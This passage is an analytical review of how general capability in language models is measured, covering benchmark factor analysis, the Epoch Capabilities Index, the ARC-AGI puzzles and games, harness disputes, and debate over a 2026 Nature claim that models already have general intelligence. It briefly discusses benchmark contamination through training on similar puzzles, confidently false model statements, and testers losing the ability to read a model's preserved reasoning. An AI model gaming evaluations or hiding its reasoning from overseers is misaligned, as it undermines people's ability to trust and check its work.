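The researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, giving the four tests a total variance of 4. They then find the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variance. In these simple cases, the best combination weights all four tests equally, and the variance it captures equals the sum of any one test's correlations with all four tests, including its correlation of 1 with itself. In Case A that is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.4, or 85% of the total. In Case B it is 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2, or 55%. Case B also has a sizeable second component, which contrasts law and history with maths and coding and captures 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4, or 35%.

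Statisticians call this version principal component analysis. Strict factor analysis does much the same after setting aside the variation unique to each test. Every correlation is positive in both cases, but only Case A looks like a single ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically captures 40–60% of the variance in human testing. So a figure like the 55% in Case B means little without the size of the second component.

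Krakauer collected published scores for 39 language models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Many scores were missing, but eight benchmarks had enough data to compare. All 28 correlations between pairs of these benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. His main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, which cover broad exam questions, school arithmetic, competition maths, short programs and graduate science.

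| Models | Number | Share of the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The trend matters because later models are better at nearly everything, which makes any two tests correlate. Removing the trend still leaves a strong common component. Krakauer's "rise and fall" refers to the change between the last two rows. In his view, developers first took the same approach, using larger models and more data, and then began to specialise in reasoning, tools and code. On four benchmarks the share fell to 64% after September 2024, but that figure is based on only four models.

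Each period includes only seven models, and there are more ordinary explanations for the fall in correlations. The earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so general progress had more time to raise the earlier correlations. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which brought some of the tests closer to saturation. In Krakauer's own significance test, every group large enough to analyse had only one reliable component.

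He also subtracts the largest component and examines what is left. Scores on competition maths and graduate science still correlate positively, as do those on school arithmetic and programming, but correlations across these two pairs are mostly negative. Krakauer reads the negative correlations as a trade-off, in which improving one skill weakens another. The grouping is plausible, but the negative signs are weak evidence of a trade-off. Removing a component that weights five tests almost equally forces each model's leftover scores to add up to nearly zero, so a high leftover score on one test must be offset by low ones on others. If the leftovers vary by similar amounts, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

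Newer data on more models still show one dominant factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined a July 2026 leaderboard of 421 model configurations, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the largest component accounted for 79% of the variance. Four benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools, but they did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

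Zhu then tested whether a model's other scores could predict its result on one of these four work benchmarks. A simple average of the other 11 scores explained 77% of the variance, and a version with three factors explained 81%. The gain was small and disappeared with some prediction methods. This suggests that a general level explains most of the variation in scores and that more specific factors also play a small part. The number of factors researchers find also depends on their rules for deciding which ones to keep. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier study that found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though comprehension was correlated with the other two.

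A dominant factor does not establish that the models have a single underlying ability. Developers train them on overlapping text and target many of the same benchmarks, which could produce the correlations without any common mechanism. Krakauer draws a similar distinction in people between *g* as a statistical pattern and *g* as a cause. Correlations also do not reflect how hard each test is for models in general. If every model scored 40 points lower at counting objects than at law, the correlation between the two tests could still be perfect. Models can therefore show a strong general factor and still all share a serious weakness.

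Dhar and colleagues propose to stop looking for an underlying intelligence and to measure generality directly, as average performance over the range of tasks that matters. They find that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, than on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They give charts without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to judge how large the disagreement is. Someone would also still have to choose the range of tasks, so the problem of the missing task list remains. They also usefully show mathematically that the error in such an average has two parts, one that shrinks with more questions per task and another that shrinks only with more tasks. Even a million questions about a handful of tasks would leave the second part almost unchanged. Their final formula combines the two parts, which obscures this distinction.

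### One number for general capability

If a general level accounts for most of the differences between models, it is worth trying to measure. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one. Their results show how much harder the newer one is, so models tested on only one of the two can be placed on the same scale.

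Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of a model on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A statistical procedure estimates all three together from the scores. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and an *α* of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or about 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, is equally difficult on this scale but has an *α* of only 0.08, so the same model should score about 59%.

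Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. It estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the data from before 2023 are shaky. In a later analysis, it found a steady rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year, the best models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about 11 months and on WeirdML in about two and a half years.

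The index assumes that capability can be measured on a single scale, but does not test this. A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the size of a point depends on the statistical model, much as going from IQ 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. The growth rate is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than of how much more capable models become each year. Epoch AI itself warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its field. AlphaFold could not get a score, since the index requires results on at least four benchmarks and AlphaFold cannot attempt them.

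### Uneven ability

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis described current systems as having "jagged intelligence". A Google DeepMind model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet such models still made mistakes in elementary maths (Observer, 2026). The contrast remained in November, when Mowshowitz reported the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and, in the same issue, called AI systems remarkably bad at writing. This view of their writing is one reader's taste, but it fits what one would expect from training that depends on checkable answers.

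Controlled tests show that models can perform unevenly within a single task. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player searches several boxes for a hidden token and must avoid reopening any that cannot contain it. The models had a full record of their earlier moves, so they did not need to remember anything. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version, and its scores varied widely across three identical runs. The 11 people who took the test averaged 0.90 without any record of their moves.

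On a test of abstract patterns, people found the picture version much easier than the symbol version, while models did better with symbols. The human groups were small, and the models date from 2025, so the gaps may have closed since. The results still support the warning in *Cognitive Dark Matter* about human intuitions. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a single general factor across 156 models, so a strong general factor and odd failures can occur together.

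An average can hide such failures. A hospital might want a model to read doses from photographed charts, and have a choice of two that both average 90% on ten tests. One scores 90% on every test, while the other scores 100% on nine and 0% on reading tables in photographs. The averages give the hospital no reason to prefer either, although the second model is useless to it and possibly dangerous. Dhar and colleagues similarly note that, of two systems with the same average, one may fail only on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. The system that fails on trivial tasks is harder to supervise, because people seldom check the easy parts.

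The hospital would learn more by testing the models on its own charts, in the format and with the tools its staff will use. It should include easy charts and run the models on each chart several times, since a single success may be luck. This is quite manageable for one use, but a developer cannot do it for every use. Much of the testing therefore falls to the organisations that adopt a model, many of which have little experience with it.

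They may also have to repeat it with each new version. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. After some weeks, though, he judged that it had become more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and he kept mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion rather than a measurement, but an organisation that upgraded based on the index alone could lose something it relied on.

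## ARC-AGI: testing whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task

Only unfamiliar tasks can show whether a language model learns well or has just had broad training. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that researchers hoping to build general AI should measure learning itself, and he published a set of puzzles to do this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It has since grown into three tests, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, runs them.

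### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that playing chess well is evidence of broader learning ability in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and probably at learning other things too. The chess skill of IBM's Deep Blue instead reflected the intelligence of its engineers. After it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, they had a program that could play chess and knew how to build another, but neither the program nor that knowledge was much use beyond similar board games.

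Developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data. He imagines a program that only stores situations with good responses to them, and handles each new situation by reusing the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game but would still be unable to do anything else. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

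Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks. The measure must account for what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems reach the same standard at a new game, the one that needed less prior knowledge and practice is more intelligent. The system's developers must not know the tasks in advance, because they could then prepare it for them.

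This is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can easily measure how much relevant experience is in trillions of words of training text. The ARC tests avoid this problem by using tasks where such experience ideally doesn't help.

### The grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. Here is a small invented example, with digits for colours and 0 for the background:

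```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
input      output      input      output      input      output
3 3 0 0    3 3 0 0     3 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 4 0 0    ?
3 0 0 0    3 0 0 0     3 0 5 5    0 0 5 5     0 4 0 7
0 0 0 5    0 0 0 0     0 0 5 5    0 0 5 5     0 4 0 7
```

Several rules fit the first example: erase the 5s, keep the shape on the left, or keep the larger shape. In the second example the 5s remain and the shape on the left disappears, so only "keep the larger shape" fits both. The answer to the test is the column of three 4s, without the 7s. Neither colour appeared in the examples, so a solver who had learned a rule about particular colours could not apply it.

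Solving the puzzle requires no schooling, only basic ideas such as "object" and "larger". Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help, and the foundation keeps the official test puzzles secret. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

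Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) records 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, although the later model was far better at almost everything else. Scores rose with reasoning models. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 could solve about half of ARC-AGI-1, but it got no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition reached 24%. GPT-5.2 then scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* compares that cost with what human participants were paid, which was $5 per puzzle plus a fee for turning up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

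The foundation suspects that part of this improvement came from developers training models on similar puzzles, knowingly or not. A developer could have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the reasoning that worked. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC puzzles assign those colours to those digits, but the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC. The model had clearly seen ARC puzzles in training, but this is weak evidence about how it solved the secret ones, since the public puzzles had been online for years.

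### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. At release, models were told in their prompt only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win and how to submit their moves.

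Suppose a player presses a key and a square moves left. Another key moves it up until it hits a line and stops. The player might guess that the line is a wall and that a similar square across the grid is the place to reach, and then plan a route. If nothing happens when the square gets there, the guess about the goal was wrong. The player has to explore, work out the rules, choose a goal and plan, whereas an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle provides all the evidence at the start. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

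The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To check that the games differed from one another, they tested whether a single program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Twenty-five games are public. The foundation uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

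The score depends on how many actions a system takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, then

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

up to a cap of 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would earn 1%, except that the testers stop it at five times. Later levels count for more: level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times, and so on. Take a game with five levels, so that the weights add up to 15. A system that matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3 and then gets stuck scores (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%, though it finished 60% of the levels. A score of 0.5% therefore does not mean that a model won one game in 200.

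*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this formula counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one without affecting its score. The formula is therefore a good measure of how much a system learns from each move, but it doesn't measure how much computation the system needs.

### From under 1% to 100%

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
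|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | standard |
| about June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | keeps the model's reasoning |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not stated |
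| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not stated |

The early scores are not strictly comparable with later ones. The best score at launch was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize then made the scoring slightly more lenient, which probably explains the higher figure of 0.50% in the April version of its paper. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize also reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next and, because of the cost, did not retest earlier models. The new wording may have helped Opus 4.8 a little, but it can hardly explain the rise over the summer, because it was already in use by then.

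ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models from stronger ones. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Many models now score close to either zero or 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it could win.

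### Which system took the test?

Scores on the games can depend on the harness as much as on the model. OpenAI complained about the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

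OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised the history when it grew too long (OpenAI calls this compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. In the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,098. In ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction, it scored 99.9% and the run cost $18,817. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

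Astra's 99.9% spread quickly, often next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that the like-for-like comparison was Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%. Comparing the two with memory switched on is less exact, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the easier public games and Astra's 99.9% from the private ones. Astra scored much higher in both comparisons.

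ARC Prize argues that the standard harness is fair because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with such an interface. Its strongest evidence comes from a harness that researchers at Duke University built after studying three of the public games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the skill in the first result evidently came from the people who designed the harness, and Chollet had described how developers can raise a system's performance in this way.

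But that evidence is a weak argument against OpenAI's two settings. They contain no advice about games, and OpenAI uses them for all kinds of work in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The people who set the human baseline also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. They would surely do worse too if they lost those memories after every move and had only some notes. The Decoder raises the narrower question of whether ARC Prize treated OpenAI's models unfairly by testing them through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

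The adapter score seems the better guide to what a model can do in actual use, because users get the memory features along with the model. The standard score is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize now publishes both. General features are easy to distinguish from tailored help in OpenAI's case, but this may become harder as companies refine their own harnesses. TNW mentions an Nvidia harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level. That result is less impressive the more the harness's designers had the games in mind.

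The adapter brings out more of the model's ability, but it has another drawback. Testers have less to inspect, because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. In the standard harness, Astra had to write down anything it would need later, and it invented a compact notation to do so. It recorded one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A person who knows the game can check such a note against the model's next moves.

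### How good are people at it?

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans because it kept only games in which at least two testers finished every level. It tried each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones. These results add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%, and on one game only two of 14 players finished.

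The baseline *h* has also changed. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level, but found that one lucky early choice could decide a score, so it switched to the median player among those who completed the level. This median excludes people who got stuck, but their failures lower the average human score, which OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records at 48% on the public games. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol with its memory intact was within ten points of the average tester in July, when its official leaderboard score was 7.8%.

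The "100%" for people and "under 1%" for AI measure different things. The human figure means that at least one person solved each game, while the AI figure is an average with a steep penalty for wasted moves. A forum commenter, momom2, calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to get a striking result. That is too harsh, since the foundation published its rules and had good reason to drop games that people could not solve.

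The sources disagree on smaller points, such as the number of participants, which is 486 in the foundation's paper and 458 in its report on human performance. ARC Prize also states that people and models received identical information. The content was the same, but people saw coloured pictures while the models read each grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend on perception rather than planning. A separate study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), collected 144 successful games from 64 people who talked through their thinking as they played. It is useful for seeing how people form and drop guesses, but it would make a poor baseline because its instructions put detailed talk ahead of speed and it includes only successful games.

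Astra took fewer actions than the official baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". If anything, this understates the result, since the typical participant did not finish the typical game. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

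### After the test is beaten

OpenAI presented Astra as the start of the AGI era, but ARC Prize disagreed. It had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, while the real world is much more complicated and open-ended. ARC Prize can consistently hold that a system lacks something people have if it cannot learn a simple game, even though learning one does not rule out other gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had raised a related worry that the whole series might measure a talent for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

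Astra's result is nonetheless hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat what they have memorised. The private games were new, nobody explained the rules, and random play almost never gets past the early levels. The main doubt, which Chollet raised in 2019, is that a system can score well because of extensive practice. The scoring formula counts a system's moves inside the game but not its practice in training, so a company could get a high score by training its model on thousands of similar games. Nobody can tell from the scores whether any company did. The best check would be to test systems on a new kind of game that developers had no chance to prepare for, using results from the first few days. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself, but it had not listed a fourth test on its results page by late November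 2026.

The recorded games are still useful for finding out why a model fails. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare it with the models' reasoning. This comparison can show whether a model misread the grid or understood the game but planned badly, which matters to anyone trying to correct the model. The method works only when researchers can read the reasoning.

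ARC-AGI-3 was useful as a warning only briefly, although designing its games had taken a dedicated studio, 414 candidates and nearly 2,900 attempts by human players. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that Chollet would regard any rapid improvement in scores as real progress towards AGI. The best standard score then rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 a little over one. A regulator planning to act on the warning would have had only those eight weeks, and would have spent part of them finding out whether the July score reflected the model or its harness.

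## The 2026 argument in Nature that language models already have general intelligence

ARC Prize refused to treat even near-perfect scores on its games as proof of AGI. In February 2026, a month before the games came out, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist had set a lower standard for AGI. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes and calls the evidence clear. *Nature* invited the article and published it as a Comment, which is an opinion piece, not a peer-reviewed paper.

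Similar claims had appeared before. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argued that leading language models are general in the same sense as ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that people could program for many purposes. Chen and colleagues also spelled out their standard and answered a long list of objections.

### The argument and its premises

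Their argument has five premises:

1. General intelligence means enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth is ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. Depth is strong performance within them. No exact threshold exists, but people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it.
2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking or abilities beyond any person's.
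3. People credit one another with it on the basis of behaviour. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head first, and no single test decides the matter.
4. The same standard should apply to machines.
5. Current language models meet that standard, on stronger evidence than we demand of individual people.

It follows from these premises that current language models have general intelligence, so anyone who disagrees has to reject at least one of them. The second premise is the easiest to accept. Nobody is good at everything, so failing at one task doesn't by itself show that a model lacks general intelligence.

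Chen and colleagues reach a more generous verdict than the Google DeepMind grid partly because they hold models only to the standard we apply to one person, whereas even the grid's "Competent" level requires more breadth than any one person has. Models had also improved a good deal since the grid's 2023 ratings.

### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson sets out in the University of California's account of the article:

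- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judge that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they do not require the third because so few people would meet it. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis reported in November 2026 would be an obvious candidate for the third tier, though a mathematician worked on the proof with Claude.

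The lowest tier is named after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge machines by whether they could pass for human in written conversation. Jones and Bergen ran the best-known recent version of this test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In two preregistered, randomised, controlled experiments on separate groups of people, each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. An interrogator who could not tell them apart would choose the machine about half the time.

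| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instruction | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Interrogators had to pick one of the two, so they chose GPT-4.5 nearly three times as often as the real person. LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from chance. The bottom two rows show that such a test reveals little about ability. GPT-4o and ELIZA did about equally badly, although GPT-4o can translate and write programs and ELIZA can do neither. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, suggests why. The reasons interrogators gave had more to do with style and with social and emotional cues than with intelligence as traditionally understood.

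The argument therefore depends mostly on the expert tier, which presents two difficulties. As Mitchell warned, a good exam score is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's. The evidence also comes from several systems, whereas a person's general intelligence belongs to a single mind. GPT-4.5 passed for human, while a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in mathematics. This second difficulty has probably shrunk, since developers now sell single models that can do most of what the first two tiers describe.

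### Five objections and the replies

Philosophers went through the replies in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

Some critics think language models lack the representation of the physical world that understanding requires. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A language model shows this ability if it correctly describes what water would do in an upturned glass on a space station. Ali Hasan objects that they ignore the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules. The man could also answer the question about the glass perfectly without understanding it.

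Hasan is right that the reply leaves understanding aside. But as a test of prediction it is harder than it looks, because testers can choose circumstances that the training never covered. AlphaFold 3 failed a test of this kind on altered proteins. The evidence for language models is mixed, and a contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, cites studies on both sides.

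Chen and colleagues say that requiring a general intelligence to have a body is an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story finds this puzzling because they define a generally intelligent system as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then complain when someone points to a human task that models cannot do.

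The inconsistency is real but easy to repair. The general column of Google DeepMind's grid covers only non-physical tasks, and Chen and colleagues could adopt the same restriction if they admitted that it was a choice. Will Conner has a better objection, that the case for a body was always about adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. Researchers can test this without a body. GPT-6 Astra has since learned unfamiliar games from feedback on its own moves, so at least simple kinds of adaptation do not seem to require a body.

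Chen and colleagues accept that language models lack autonomy, in that they do not set their own goals and usually act only when a user asks. They compare a model to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when consulted. Conner calls this argument far too quick. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, and says he would ask a student who made this argument to write more.

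The fullest version of this objection, from a contributor to Leiter Reports, rests on the word "general". In a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so something has to work out what is worth doing. If the user always does this, the contributor argues, the general intelligence belongs to the user, and the model is only a very long menu. This shows that someone must choose the goal, but not that whoever works out how to reach it must also have chosen it. A tax adviser who acts only when a client calls still needs plenty of intelligence. Choosing a goal is also hard to separate from working out how to reach it in practice. Astra was told to win but had to discover what winning meant in each game. Another contributor thinks models lack self-chosen goals probably because companies want predictable products, in which case a different developer could decide otherwise.

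One objection is that models need far more examples than children do to learn. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi thinks the gap is too large for this comparison. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language, and notes that deaf people who sign and read take in far less and are fully intelligent. A model trained on ten trillion tokens has had 50,000 times the 200 million estimate.

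The chess analogy holds for skill at chess, but if both masters took up an unfamiliar game, most people would bet on the one who had learned chess faster. For Chollet, that ability to learn faster is intelligence. Both sides accept that models need far more text than people do, but they disagree about whether "intelligence" refers to what a system can do now or to how readily it can learn something else.

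One objection to the argument is that language models confidently make false statements. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and assert them confidently, and that models now make things up less often. *Why language models hallucinate* describes a case that this reply leaves out. Researchers asked a leading open-source model for the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

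A commenter on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can usually say where her answers are likely to be weak. Some evidence suggests that language models are worse at this than people. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the material itself mentioned the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues are right that errors do not rule out intelligence, but a colleague who is wrong one time in twenty is much easier to work with if she says when she is unsure.

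### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the definition itself, arguing on Daily Nous that intelligence cannot consist of behaviour alone. In principle, he writes, a large enough table could store a suitable answer to everything anyone might type. It would do every task that people can set through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent.

No one could build the table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of just 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin says this does not matter because his point is conceptual, and he is right. The table refutes Chen and colleagues if they mean that doing the tasks simply *is* general intelligence, but an imaginary exception barely weakens their argument if they mean that behaviour is good *evidence* of it, which is how their third premise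 reads.

The size of the table matters because language models are far too small to work by looking up stored answers. Even GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers to arithmetic problems. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

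His other argument is harder to answer. We infer intelligence from behaviour because it is the best explanation, he says, and a good explanation uses everything we know, including how the system came about. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a shop known to stock convincing fakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the point exact:

odds after = odds before × *p*(behaviour | ability) / *p*(behaviour | no ability)

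In an invented example, a person or machine with a certain ability passes a hard exam 90% of the time, and a person without it passes 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the person has the ability by 90. A machine without the ability might pass 60% of the time because it may have seen the questions in training, so a pass multiplies its odds by only 1.5. It is therefore not biased to give the machine's pass less weight. GPT-4's failure on recent Codeforces problems shows that exposure to test questions in training was a practical concern.

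Chen and colleagues' fourth premise is defensible if "the same standard" means the same standard of proof, but not if it means that the same behaviour is always equally strong evidence. The remedy is to test machines on material they cannot have seen. This would not satisfy Maudlin, who said no when another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him on its own.

### Designed systems and human minds

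In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. We do not fully understand how human minds work, and our concept of intelligence comes from them. But we built language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. He thinks this mechanism explains everything they do, so there is no need to invoke intelligence as well. To show that they have AGI, someone would have to find behaviour that the mechanism cannot explain.

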